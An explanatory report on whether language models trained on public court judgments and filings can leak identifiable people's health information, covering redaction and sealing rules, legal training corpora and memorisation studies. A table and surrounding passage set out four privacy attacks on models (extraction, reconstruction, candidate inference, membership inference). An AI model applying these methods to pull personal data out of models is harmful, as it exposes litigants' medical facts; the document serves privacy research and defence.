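# Can language models trained on public court records leak health information about identifiable people?

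## Court records, language models and what counts as a leak

Court records are the documents that courts create or receive while deciding cases, and in many countries anyone may read most of them. They often describe the illnesses, injuries and treatment of named people, because many cases depend on those facts. Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from a very large collection of text, called a training corpus, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Some of these corpora include court judgments. This raises the questions of whether someone could use a model trained on court records to learn about the health of a person who appears in them, how likely that is, and what would make it less likely. Researchers have audited corpora, planted test records, attacked released models and tried to name the people in anonymised judgments. Most of this work concerns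 names or clinical text, and very little of it measures health facts from court records.

"Health information" here means any statement about a person's diagnosis, injury, treatment, disability or mental state, whether or not a health privacy law covers it. The definition is this broad because courts, unlike hospitals, usually don't have to keep such facts confidential when they hear them in a lawsuit.

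### What a public court record contains

The basic unit of US federal court records is the case file, which U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website, defines as a docket sheet plus all the documents filed in the case. The docket sheet is a running list of the parties, events and filings. The parties file documents such as complaints, motions and sworn statements, often with exhibits attached, which can include a doctor's report. The judge adds orders and opinions, which give the written reasons for a decision.

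Much of the material in a case stays out of the court file. The Digital Media Law Project lists evidence that the parties exchanged but never filed, exhibits that the judge did not admit, and the judge's own notes. A hospital chart that a defendant obtains before trial therefore stays with the lawyers unless one of them files it. Courts also close some documents to the public. Winn (2004), in *Online Court Records*, gives the example of presentence reports, in which federal probation officers describe a defendant's health, mental condition, family and finances.

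Most of the remaining records are online. PACER, the federal courts' electronic access service, holds millions of documents and charges for many of them, though opinions are free. Most files from before 1999 exist on paper, according to U.S. Courts. PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that documents in social security and immigration cases may be unavailable to the general public. Filers must remove a short list of identifiers, such as Social Security numbers and birth dates, but the list does not include diagnoses.

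Agencies that decide benefit and compensation claims also publish their decisions, which are usually entirely about health. Their practice on names varies widely. The Missouri Department of Labor's *Workers' Compensation Appeals Decisions* page lists appeals by the claimant's first and last name. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals puts its decisions since 1992 online, but a federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires it to remove personal identifiers first. Ontario's workplace insurance tribunal (WSIAT) goes further and generally removes the names of workers, relatives, co-workers and even small towns, according to its *Protecting Worker and Employer Privacy* (2009). Veterans' Affairs New Zealand's *Decisions of the Board* is an online table that gives the grounds of each appeal, and one entry from January 2026 specifies a malignant brain tumour. The board can restrict names if an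 appellant asks.

### How a language model learns and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, software compares the model's probabilities at each position in the corpus with the token that actually comes next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Developers train the model first on a broad corpus (pretraining) and sometimes again on a smaller, specialised one (fine-tuning).

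Training mostly teaches the model general patterns, but the model can also retain specific text or facts, which is called memorisation. Carlini (2020) illustrates this with a nursery rhyme in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*. After "Mary had a little", a model will give "lamb" a very high probability. But if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might produce "wombat" instead. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between a nursery rhyme and a person's diagnosis, so a model could memorise a diagnosis in the same way.

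When a person types a prompt into the finished model, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If it draws at random from the few most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, the same question can produce different answers. How much the user sees also matters. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, assume an attacker who can read the full list of next-token probabilities through a programming interface, whereas someone using an ordinary chatbot sees only the words.

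### What counts as a leak

A model leaks health information when its output lets someone learn a true health fact about a person they can identify, and that fact came from the training data. A false statement is not a leak, though it may be defamatory. A true story about an unidentifiable patient is not a leak either, but a patient can be identifiable without being named. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify 63 to 87 percent of the US population. The hardest part to establish is that the fact came from the training data.

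Orla Venn, an invented litigant, is a bus driver who sues her employer over a fall at work. The judge dismisses the claim and writes, "Ms Venn has had epilepsy since 2014 and takes valproate for it." A model trains on the judgment. When someone later asks it about Venn's health, four things can happen besides a refusal or an "I don't know".

- The model repeats the judge's sentence word for word.
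- It states the correct association in new words, for instance that Venn is epileptic.
- It produces a guess from general patterns. Drivers who fall at work often have back trouble or, more rarely, seizures, and the model would give much the same answer for any other driver's name.
- It produces an invention, such as multiple sclerosis, perhaps with a non-existent case number attached.

Only verbatim repetition and the correct association are leaks. A correct guess is not a leak, though it can do Venn the same damage if an employer believes it. A stranger cannot tell from the output which of the four has occurred. A researcher can ask the same question about other names and see whether the answer changes. A better test is to train a second model without the judgment and compare the two, but this is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it with a commercial model.

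Careless tests count a model's guesses as memorization. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined memorization of email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They gave models the 100 tokens that came before each address in the training corpus. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed about 1 percent of the addresses correctly. When it succeeded, the prompt already contained, on average, about 90 percent of the address in some form, typically because it included the person's name, compared with 50 percent when it failed. Once the researchers excluded prompts with such cues, recovery fell to nearly zero.

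That result should make readers wary of any headline leak rate, but it does not carry over directly to diagnoses. Luo and colleagues measured shared characters, and "epilepsy" shares almost none with "Orla Venn". In a judgment, the cues to a diagnosis come from the meaning of the surrounding words. A model that has just processed the word "valproate", a drug used to treat epilepsy, can fill in "epilepsy" without having trained on the case.

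A model can also repeat text verbatim without correctly linking a person to the information in it. To build *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, researchers planted chat logs in the training corpus and then tested whether the models could link each username to the personal traits behind the chats. The models memorised the chats but gave no meaningful probability to the right traits. Models may find it easier to link a name to a diagnosis in a judgment, since judges tend to write the two close together, while the chats only implied the traits.

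If a chatbot with live web search finds Venn's judgment online and summarises it, the fact comes from the web page, not from the model's parameters. Taking the page down stops this but does not change a model that has already trained on the text.

### Four attacks on one litigant

Researchers test for leaks by attacking the model themselves. In all four standard attacks, the attacker can query the model. The attacks differ mainly in how much information the attacker has at the start.

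| Attack | What the attacker has at the start | What the attacker does | What the attacker has at the end, if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No copy of the judgment, and perhaps not even Venn's name | Has the model generate text, at random or about a name, and looks for passages that seem memorised | A passage linking Venn to epilepsy |
| Reconstruction | The judgment with one detail blanked out, such as the name | Asks the model to fill the blank | The missing name, and so the identity of the driver with epilepsy |
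| Candidate inference | The same blanked judgment and a list of ten drivers that includes Venn | Compares the probability the model gives each name in the blank | The most probable name on the list |
| Membership inference | The complete judgment | Checks whether the model is unusually confident on this text | Whether the judgment was in the training corpus |

Extraction is the most worrying attack because it requires the least from the attacker. Candidate inference results need the most careful reading. With ten candidate names, random guessing succeeds 10 percent of the time, so a success rate of 15 percent is a much weaker finding than it sounds. Lukas and colleagues formally defined extraction, reconstruction and candidate inference, and tested them on models fine-tuned on court cases and other texts. They hid names and similar identifiers, but an attacker could just as easily hide the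 diagnosis and keep the name. That version is closer to what a curious employer would want, but it is also the one in which a good guess is easiest to mistake for a leak.

The attacker learns nothing about Venn from membership inference alone, because the attacker has already read the judgment. But membership inference has two uses. Carlini describes it as the sorting step in extraction. The attacker generates a great deal of text and keeps the passages on which one model is much more confident than another of equal quality. In some corpora, membership is also sensitive in itself. If a model was trained only on notes about cancer patients, evidence that a person's record was among them reveals the disease. The same would hold for a corpus made up entirely of injury compensation decisions.

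### Why "already public" does not settle the matter

An obvious objection is that Venn's epilepsy was never secret, since anyone could read the judgment. Lawyers met this argument when courts moved their files online, and their main reply is practical obscurity, the protection a public record had when finding it took effort. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision about FBI rap sheets, which are compiled criminal histories. The Court held that the FBI could withhold them even though much of the content was public somewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Justice summary, the Court reasoned that a computerised compilation carries its own privacy interest. The case concerned freedom-of-information requests, not court files, but writers on court records soon borrowed the term.

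Bailey and Burkell, in *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication*, apply it to Canadian courts. Court files were fully open, but most people never went to a courthouse to read a stranger's file, so the health details in injury cases stayed effectively private. Winn makes the related point that courts cannot apply their paper rules to electronic files and expect the same balance between access and privacy. A model that leaks these details would make them even easier to find, because the person asking would not need a case number, a PACER account or any knowledge that a lawsuit had taken place.

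The other reply draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each social setting has its own norms about who may pass what to whom. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) summarises the theory as holding that those norms are legitimate insofar as they serve the purposes of the setting. Five things define a flow of information: its subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms of the transfer. Venn tells her neurologist about her seizures in confidence. Her employer's lawyer presents them to the judge as evidence, and the judge describes them to the public as reasons for a ruling. A model reveals them to whoever types her name, with no ruling attached. The subject and type of information stay the same throughout, but the sender, recipient and terms change.

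Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, build on Nissenbaum to argue that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended", and that developers should train models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. A court opinion seems to meet this standard because a judge writes it for publication, even though Venn never chose to appear in it. The neurologist's letter in the exhibits does not meet it, because the neurologist wrote it for another doctor. Brown and colleagues also warn that a model can accidentally preserve text that its source later changes or deletes. For a court, that would include a judgment that it anonymises after publication.

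Contextual integrity does not always favour secrecy. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) points out that the theory would also count it as a violation if patients could not tell their doctors about their health, because that would block a proper flow of information. Hood and Nissenbaum, in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, accept that a new flow may displace an old norm if it serves the courts' purposes better. They propose tagging parts of a record with rules about who may see them and on what conditions.

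### The case for open courts

Defenders of open courts hold that names and facts have to be public for justice to work. Jeremy Bentham, whom Canadian judges still quote, called publicity "the very soul of justice" because it exposes judges to scrutiny. The US Supreme Court has found a First Amendment right to attend criminal trials and a common-law right to inspect and copy judicial records, though neither right is absolute. Ardia argues in *Privacy and Court Records* that the First Amendment covers every record material to a court's decision, so a court may restrict access only after weighing the particular case, never for whole categories of records. On that view, a rule removing all medical details from court files would be unconstitutional. *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* criticizes the doctrine of practical obscurity for hindering the use of computers to open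 government information to everyone.

Bailey and Burkell collect the arguments for publishing the names of parties and witnesses. Publishing names can reveal that a judge is ruling on a relative's case. It can also lead a witness who knows that testimony is false to come forward, and it may discourage lying. Some judges add that people who choose to sue accept public scrutiny by doing so. Bailey and Burkell reply that conflict-of-interest rules already deal with the judge's relatives, that nobody has shown that later publication makes witnesses more truthful, and that many people are in court against their will. The Ontario tribunal has similarly held that the public can understand its reasons without knowing who the worker is.

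Courts have mostly favoured openness. In March 2026, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal refused to let a woman in a workers' compensation appeal appear under her initials (Carolino, 2026, *NB Court of Appeal refuses to identify worker compensation appellant*). She feared that online databases would permanently index detailed medical findings under her name, and the compensation commission did not oppose her request. The court accepted that privacy is an important interest but found that she had offered no evidence of a serious risk to it. This test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 2021 decision in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan*. It is hard to meet, but potentially stigmatising medical information is among the few kinds likely to meet it, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada recognizes privacy as a ground for sealing orders*.

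The open-courts argument is a strong case for letting people read the record, but a weaker one for every later use of it. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court refused to give broadcasters and record companies copies of the Nixon White House tapes, even though jurors and spectators had already heard them in open court. On Winn's reading, Nixon's privacy outweighed a request whose only stated purpose was commercial. A developer could answer that a model that explains the law to the public serves the purposes of open courts well. That may be true, but the model does not need Venn's diagnosis to explain the law.

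Ardia proposes requiring lawyers and litigants to omit sensitive details that are irrelevant to the case from their filings. This would keep much health information out of future training data, but it would not help Venn, because her epilepsy was the reason she lost.

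## Medical information found in court documents

Before arguing against blanket restrictions on court files, Ardia studied what such files contain with Anne Klinefelter, also of the University of North Carolina. Their article, *Privacy and Court Records: An Empirical Study* (2015), covers briefs (lawyers' written arguments) and appendices (supporting documents) submitted to the North Carolina Supreme Court from 1984 to 2000. Ardia and Klinefelter used privacy laws and scholarship to list 140 types of sensitive information in thirteen categories. They then recorded which types appeared in a stratified random sample of 504 filings, chosen by dividing the filings into groups and sampling at random within each.

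Health was one of seven categories of sensitive information that appeared much more often than the remaining six categories. The others in the more common group were location, identity, criminal proceedings, civil proceedings, assets and financial information. Most filings contained few sensitive details and a handful contained a great many, so an average per document would mislead. Criminal cases contained more of these details than civil or juvenile cases, and death penalty cases contained far more than any other type. That fits with how lawyers in death penalty cases often present a defendant's mental illness, addiction or childhood injuries as reasons for a lesser sentence.

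Ardia and Klinefelter found no real difference between briefs and appendices in the amount or kinds of sensitive information they held, although many privacy advocates had expected appendices to contain more because they reproduce raw documents. Keeping the briefs and dropping the appendices would therefore do little to protect privacy in a developer's training data. The amount of sensitive information also did not rise or fall overall across the seventeen years studied.

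The sample ends in 2000 and comes from one state's highest court, which hears few of the routine injury and benefit claims that fill lower courts and agencies. The findings also show only how often health information appears, not how often a reader could tie it to a named person, which a leak requires.

The university's law library was meanwhile putting its own collection of North Carolina Supreme Court briefs online. Downing (2014), in *UNC Law Library's Redaction of its Digitized Collection*, explains that fewer than fifty copies of each brief had existed, and that these went unredacted to selected libraries and courthouses. State guidance on redaction addressed courts and their clerks and did not mention libraries, but the library decided to redact anyway, using the program BitCurator and searches in Adobe's software. Searching works well for Social Security numbers, which have a fixed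 pattern of digits, but less well for a sentence about someone's depression, which has no such pattern.

### Which cases put medical facts on the record

Health information collects in certain kinds of case because the court cannot decide them without it.

| Kind of case | What the court or agency has to decide | Medical facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | Whether illness or injury prevents the claimant from working | Diagnoses, test results, medication and doctors' opinions, often over many years |
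| Personal injury | Who caused the injury and how much it is worth | The injury, its treatment, and earlier conditions that might explain the symptoms |
| Medical malpractice | Whether poor care harmed the patient | The course of treatment before and after the alleged mistake |
| Workers' compensation | Whether the job caused the injury, and how much lasting impairment it left | The injury, the worker's recovery, and earlier damage to the same part of the body |
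| Competency | Whether a defendant understands the proceedings well enough to stand trial | A psychiatric evaluation |
| Guardianship | Whether an adult can manage their own affairs | Evidence of dementia, intellectual disability or mental illness |

Disputes over the cause of an injury bring older medical conditions into the court file. For example, an employer who denies that a fall caused a worker's back pain will look for earlier back pain. The judge's reasons then repeat much of this medical information. *Online publication of court records* (2020) lists a statement of facts among the usual parts of a case report, and says that it describes the parties and what happened to them, sometimes at great length.

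People facing a competency or guardianship hearing are usually among those who are in court against their will.

Medical details also appear in cases that have nothing to do with health, which an audit limited to injury and disability cases would miss. Between June 2003 and December 2008, Aurora Health Care, a medical provider in Wisconsin, filed proofs of claim, the forms on which creditors state what a bankrupt person owes them, in an estimated 3,200 bankruptcy cases. Two groups of debtors sued under a Wisconsin statute on health records. According to Judge Tinder, who wrote the federal appeals court's opinion, the forms listed the debtors' medical treatment and were publicly available on the bankruptcy court's docket.

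### A medical scrubbing tool on benefit decisions

Ardia and Klinefelter's sample came from a court that handles all kinds of disputes. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) examined decisions from two US agencies that deal almost entirely with medical questions. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears claims for veterans' benefits, and the Employees' Compensation Appeals Board, part of the Department of Labor, hears claims by federal employees hurt at work. The researchers were assembling a large collection of legal text for training language models, and they wanted to know how a standard scrubbing tool, which automatically detects personal identifiers and removes or replaces them, would handle these decisions. The tool looks for the details that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, treats as identifying.

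The tool flagged something in virtually every decision. It found dates in 99 percent of decisions, and the name of a medical facility in 96 percent of the veterans' decisions and 100 percent of the compensation decisions. Only the rate for doctors' names differed sharply between the two boards. The tool found them in about 26 percent of compensation decisions and 0.36 percent of veterans' decisions. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the compensation board names doctors because fraud by physicians is more common in its field, so the public has more interest in holding them to account. The veterans' board relies on doctors who work for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

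The 99 percent figure does not measure the share of decisions that expose a patient. The veterans' board releases its decisions without the veteran's name, and the researchers did not report how often the tool found a claimant's name in either board's decisions. A date in a hospital chart usually concerns the patient, but a date in a legal decision may be that of a hearing, a filing or an earlier ruling. A hospital's name alone does not identify anyone. Henderson and colleagues present the figures mainly as a sign that sanitization tools perform poorly on text they were not designed for.

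The figures also don't cover diagnoses, because the tool does not search for them. Nearly all of these decisions very likely describe an illness or injury, since that is what the boards rule on. It remains uncertain how many veterans someone could still recognise, because counting flags does not measure that. A decision that gives a hospital, several treatment dates and a rare condition may fit only one person, even with the name removed.

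### What US rules remove, and what they leave

HIPAA covers health insurers, most health care providers and the firms that handle records for them. It doesn't cover courts or, as Henderson and colleagues note, the two boards. A hospital has to follow HIPAA's conditions when it hands over a patient's chart, but once the chart is in the court file, the court applies its own rules.

In federal civil cases the main one is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2, which took effect on December 1, 2007, together with matching rules for criminal, bankruptcy and appeal cases. The Judicial Conference (2024), the federal judiciary's policy-making body, sets out what people filing documents must black out:

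- all but the last four digits of a Social Security or taxpayer number
- the month and day of a person's birth
- all but the initials of a child's name
- all but the last four digits of a financial account number
- in criminal cases, everything in a home address except the city and state

This list is much better suited to preventing identity theft than to protecting patients. If a federal court had decided the claim of Orla Venn, the invented bus driver with epilepsy, the rule would have reduced her birth date to a year and her account numbers to four digits. The sentence in which the judge names her and mentions her epilepsy and her valproate would have stayed unchanged.

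Henderson and colleagues point out that the rule requires a filer to black out a birth date even if it is already public elsewhere. So American courts, which lean strongly towards openness, still protect the few details on the rule's list after they have been published, which bears on the argument that public facts need no protection.

States vary more in who does the redacting, and Downing describes three models they had adopted by 2014. Some states made filers redact, some let filers put sensitive details on a confidential cover sheet, and some had clerks redact a file by hand when someone asked to see it.

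Massachusetts protects medical information more in agency records than in court records. Hurtado (2021), in *[Redacted]*, a law journal note on medical, mental health and addiction details in the state's court documents, explains that agency staff can withhold or redact personal information when they release public records. But the state's highest court has held that the public records law does not apply to the courts, so its exemptions for personal information don't either. Under the courts' own rule, filers are to black out items such as government identification and account numbers, and judges are expected to leave such identifiers out of their orders. Hurtado argues that courts should adopt the exemptions that agencies use. People who expect exposure may avoid treatment or stop taking their medication, and those whose conditions become known can find it harder to get or keep a job.

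### Limits on remote and bulk access

The general federal policy, which the judiciary calls "public is public", is that whatever the public can read at the courthouse should also be available online. This policy predates the 2007 privacy rules. In a review of those rules, U.S. Courts (2011) acknowledged that the policy may reduce practical obscurity for litigants, witnesses and jurors. Downing describes a 2012 study by Helen Nissenbaum and others that tested this by searching for personal information on PACER and Google Scholar and at two New Jersey courthouses. Neither online nor courthouse access was better for every kind of search, but the courthouse records still had practical obscurity.

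Rule 5.2 limits online access to files in Social Security appeals and immigration cases, which contain a lot of personal detail. The parties and their lawyers can read the whole file online. Everyone else can read it only at the courthouse, though they can see the docket and the court's orders and opinions online. In any other case, a judge may restrict online access for good cause, according to U.S. Courts.

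This exception keeps the medical records of a person claiming disability benefits off the internet but leaves the opinion there, and the opinion has to discuss those records to explain the outcome. In *Mitze v. Saul* (2020), which FindLaw reproduces, a disability claimant asked the courts to seal the decision in her case, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit refused. The judges sympathised with claimants who feel that seeking judicial review should not make their medical information public. They also suggested that the existing remedies of anonymity, redaction and sealing might be inadequate for social security cases, but they did not propose another.

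State courts have tended to go further. In a review of privacy policies, the National Center for State Courts (2017) found that most states close whole types of case to remote access, because redacting documents one at a time is difficult and expensive. Ardia considers blanket rules like these unconstitutional when they close records altogether. They are easier to defend when the files stay open at the courthouse.

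Most such limits control who can open a file, not what happens to the text afterwards. Virginia, which gives members of the state bar secure remote access to nonconfidential court records, tried to control both. When the news company Courthouse News wanted the same access, the state's terms restricted disseminating and publishing the contents of the filings, and the company sued. Terms like these could keep a developer from copying court files in bulk to train a model. They would also stop reporters from quoting the files, which is a serious drawback for a privacy measure that leaves the files unchanged.

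### Sealing and pseudonyms

Litigants who want more protection than Rule 5.2 gives them have to ask for it, usually by requesting that the court seal a document, which closes it to the public. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]* describe the legal standard as strict. The litigant has to show a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge has to explain on the record, document by document, why sealing is justified. Appeals courts treat a failure to give this explanation as an abuse of the judge's discretion, according to *[Sealed Document]*.

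Medical records sometimes meet the standard for sealing. In *Kanellakopoulos v. Unimerica Life Insurance Company*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited three earlier cases in which federal courts had sealed them, once without either side asking. Other judges prefer to redact the sensitive parts. In *Phillips v. WakeMed*, a North Carolina case available on Justia (2021), the plaintiff wanted a set of exhibits sealed. The court refused to seal the entire exhibits because most of their content was not sensitive enough to outweigh the public's interest. It proposed redacting the "protected health information" instead, a category it took from HIPAA. HIPAA can therefore influence what a court hides even though it does not bind the court.

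Whether a court seals a document seems to depend as much on the type of document as on how private its contents are. The requests in California and North Carolina concerned documents that the parties had filed. The claimant in *Mitze* wanted to seal a court's own decision, which judges are much more reluctant to do. A later ruling that cites *Mitze*, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, took the position that people who sue must expect to lose some privacy, even over their health. Opinions are also free on PACER, so sealing works better for party filings than for the documents that are easiest to copy into a training corpus.

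Judges do not always apply the strict standard. ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026) reports that Engstrom and colleagues drew on data from more than two million federal civil cases. A Stanford Law School policy brief on the same problem (2026) reports that most sealing orders do not cite the governing standard, and that those that state one very often get it wrong. It attributes this to local court rules that misstate the law, opponents with no incentive to object, and busy judges who treat sealing as routine paperwork. Ardia's earlier review, summarised in the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *Sealed Justice*, covered more than 700 provisions in all 94 federal districts. It found similar weaknesses in the local rules, and nearly half the districts had no general rules on sealing.

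These authors worry about too much secrecy, especially when it hides dangers to public health and safety. Their findings probably also mean that the privacy of a person's medical information depends on whether someone asks the court to seal it. If Venn's lawyer moves to seal her neurologist's letter and her employer doesn't object, the judge may well agree without much thought. If nobody files the motion, the letter is public. Claimants without a lawyer are the least likely to know that they can ask.

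A pseudonym protects a litigant's privacy more than sealing a single document does, because it separates the litigant's identity from everything in the file. US courts allow pseudonyms only in exceptional circumstances. Henderson and colleagues give sexual assault as an example and observe that courts apply the standards inconsistently. They also studied the Board of Immigration Appeals, which prints some applicants' full names and uses initials for others. Mental competency, asylum, immigration status and criminal proceedings were among the subjects most closely associated with the use of initials.

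### Canada and Germany

Henderson and colleagues compared US federal courts and agencies with courts in Canada, Germany and China. None of them normally publishes birth dates, identity numbers or financial account numbers, and nearly all protect the identities of minors. American, Canadian and Chinese courts name the litigants in ordinary civil cases, but German courts remove all identifying information from their judgments.

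Canada is similar to the United States on this point. According to *Pile of Law*, Canadian decisions ordinarily make public the litigants' names and all other details of the case, though a judge may seal names in some cases about sexual offences. As in the United States, a litigant who wants privacy has to persuade the court, and the woman in New Brunswick failed to do so. Canadian tribunals can choose a different approach. Ontario's workplace insurance tribunal, for example, removes workers' names.

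The German approach protects the litigant without making the judgment less useful as an account of the law. If a German court had decided Venn's claim, the public version would still say that a bus driver with epilepsy, who took valproate, fell at work and lost the case. A model trained on it would have no name to connect with the diagnosis, but a colleague who remembered the fall would still know who the driver was.

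## Court text in training collections

Court judgments in training corpora normally include the litigants' names if they are American but not if they are German. The route American judgments take into these corpora is easy to trace because the main archive and several of the datasets along the way are public. The US nonprofit Free Law Project runs the archive, CourtListener, a free legal research website with more than 10 million opinions.

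### From the court to a bulk download

Free Law Project has copied every free opinion in PACER into a shared archive, while filings tend to arrive one at a time, as people buy them. More than 30,000 people have installed RECAP, a browser extension that sends the archive a copy of each document they buy on PACER, according to Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources*. The archive now holds tens of millions of documents, and Free Law Project regularly uploads it to the Internet Archive, a digital library.

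If a US federal court had decided the claim of Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver with epilepsy, the opinion would enter the archive without anyone requesting it. Her neurologist's letter, filed as an exhibit, would probably enter only if someone with the extension paid to read it, and after that anyone could read it for free.

Developers can download the text in bulk or have their software request it through an API. In May 2026, Free Law Project (2026) included API access in its memberships because researchers and developers had been getting stuck at the request process. Dataset makers then clean the text and combine it with other material. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists the cleaning steps for CourtListener text, such as correcting scanning errors and deleting boilerplate. These steps make the text more readable, but none concerns personal details.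 Finally, a developer downloads the dataset and trains a model on it.

Court text can also take a shorter route, when a general web crawl picks up decisions from a court's or tribunal's own website.

### The main collections

| Collection | Court and agency text | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | Opinions from CourtListener | 3.6 million |
| Pile of Law (2022) | Opinions from CourtListener | 4.5 million |
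| | Docket entries and filings from the RECAP archive | 2.0 million |
| | Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions | 840,000 |
| | Employees' Compensation Appeals Board decisions | 28,000 |
| Common Pile (2025) | Opinions from the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener | 6.7 million |

EleutherAI built The Pile from 22 sources. Court opinions, in a part called FreeLaw, make up 6.12 percent of the final mix. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they gave extra weight to sources they considered high in quality, so a model trains on FreeLaw one and a half times for every pass over the whole collection. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) explain in *Datasheet for the Pile* that they used only opinions and left out dockets as "broadly administrative", and privacy does not appear to have been a reason.

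Pile of Law does include filings, namely briefs, exhibits and interim rulings from the RECAP archive. They go back only to 2018 because the archive limits download speed. Even so, they contain about 7 billion words, compared with about 10 billion in the opinions. These two million documents are a small part of what the archive now holds, so a developer with more time could collect many more.

Common Pile's 6.7 million cases come mostly from the Caselaw Access Project, a set of nearly 40 million pages of US court decisions from the past 365 years. Many of the people in them are long dead, so the total overstates how many living litigants the collection exposes. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) built Common Pile in response to copyright disputes and included only public domain and openly licensed text. Government writing is an obvious source because work by US federal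 employees has no copyright. KL3M, a smaller collection with a stricter licensing rule, consists almost entirely of government documents.

Developers who want to avoid copyright trouble have a reason to train on more court text, because judgments can be free of copyright, but a judgment can still contain somebody's diagnosis. Leaving out copyrighted text should also benefit patients by excluding most medical exhibits, since a document such as a neurologist's letter is not a government work.

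### Why filings matter more than opinions

A judge writing an opinion chooses the medical facts that explain the ruling. The judge in Venn's case needed one sentence about her epilepsy. The neurologist's letter might also cover her other conditions, her family history and what she said about her mood. No judge would edit the letter before it became public, and the federal redaction rule would leave the diagnoses in place.

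This argument is strong, but nobody has measured the difference between filings and opinions. Ardia and Klinefelter compared briefs with appendices and found that a few documents held a great many sensitive details, which suggests that the risk from filings is concentrated in a small number of exhibits.

*Pile of Law* notes that dockets generally don't include evidence that neither side refers to, which reduces the risk. Limits on online access to Social Security appeals also reduce it, because they probably keep most of those claimants' medical records out of the RECAP archive. Any one fact is at greater risk in an opinion than in an exhibit, because websites and later judges copy opinions, and models memorise repeated text more easily. Filings add more medical detail to a corpus than opinions do, but a model may be more likely to retain the single sentence in Venn's opinion.

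### What the dataset makers filtered

Henderson and colleagues reviewed five major papers on pretraining data, including those on GPT-3 and The Pile, and found that all five removed duplicates but none filtered out private information.

Pile of Law checked only for Social Security numbers, which CourtListener already tries to remove. It gives two reasons for going no further. Some courts ask anyone who reproduces their decisions to keep them accurate, and automatic tools make mistakes. Lawyers also refer to cases by the parties' names, so masking every name in "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote" would hide which case and which judge is meant.

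The second reason holds for opinions but is weak for exhibits. Lawyers cite *Brown* as precedent but don't cite a neurologist's letter that way, so a dataset maker could mask the names in medical exhibits without damaging any legal citations. Even in opinions, the problem comes mostly from software that masks every name, since German lawyers cite judgments that omit the litigants' names.

Kandpal and colleagues released Common Pile in a fairly raw form and in the filtered version they used for training. Their privacy filter replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which judgments rarely include for litigants. They also removed one of any two documents that shared more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences, which should eliminate the second copy of an opinion found in both sources. Neither step would change the sentence about Venn.

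### Audits of personal data

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that developers use to train image models. They took a random 0.1 percent sample, or 12.8 million images with captions, and used software to extract any text inside the images. They then searched that text and the captions with keywords and with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal details, and counted only the items they confirmed by hand.

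Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but hand checks showed that many of its detections were false, and it mislabeled random strings of digits and letters as identity numbers. A keyword search for résumés found 3,634 downloadable images, of which hand checks found only 805, or 22 percent, to be legible and not obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to real people through an online profile or news story that shared at least three details with the résumé. From those 168, they estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 such résumés. The actual number could be higher because a keyword search misses some documents and the text searches covered only English.

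The audit provides little information about health. Presidio labeled about 8,900 captions and 8,200 image texts "medical", but the paper reports no confirmed total for that label. Many of these may be identifiers such as health card numbers, not diagnoses, because Presidio is best at spotting names and numbers in fixed formats. The researchers did confirm by hand that some résumés gave a person's disability status, and that one image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They also searched systematically for names next to a person's religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation and confirmed 142 cases, but they did not run the same search for illness.

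They also did not examine court text, where such a search would probably produce more false matches. A judgment about an injury names the judge, the lawyers, the doctors and the parties to earlier cases, and most of those names are unrelated to the diagnosis in the next sentence.

Two studies come closest to auditing health information in legal training text, but neither measured how often court text used for training links a named person to a medical fact. Henderson and colleagues' test on agency decisions did not search for diagnoses, and Ardia and Klinefelter's count did not cover a training corpus.

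That study would not be especially hard, because The Pile, Pile of Law and Common Pile have all been open to researchers. Applying Ardia and Klinefelter's method to a few hundred opinions and filings from Pile of Law would give a first estimate. It would measure only what a model could have memorised. Hong and colleagues point out that personal information in training data does not guarantee that a model will leak it.

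### What developers disclose

Developers of open models disclose the most. Biderman and colleagues list GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao as models trained on The Pile. They also list a paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which the training data included FreeLaw. The list dates from January 2022, so it shows only that training on court opinions was already common by then. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Common Pile and published both the models and the training data. When the training data is public, a researcher can check whether a particular judgment was in it before testing whether the model has memorized it.

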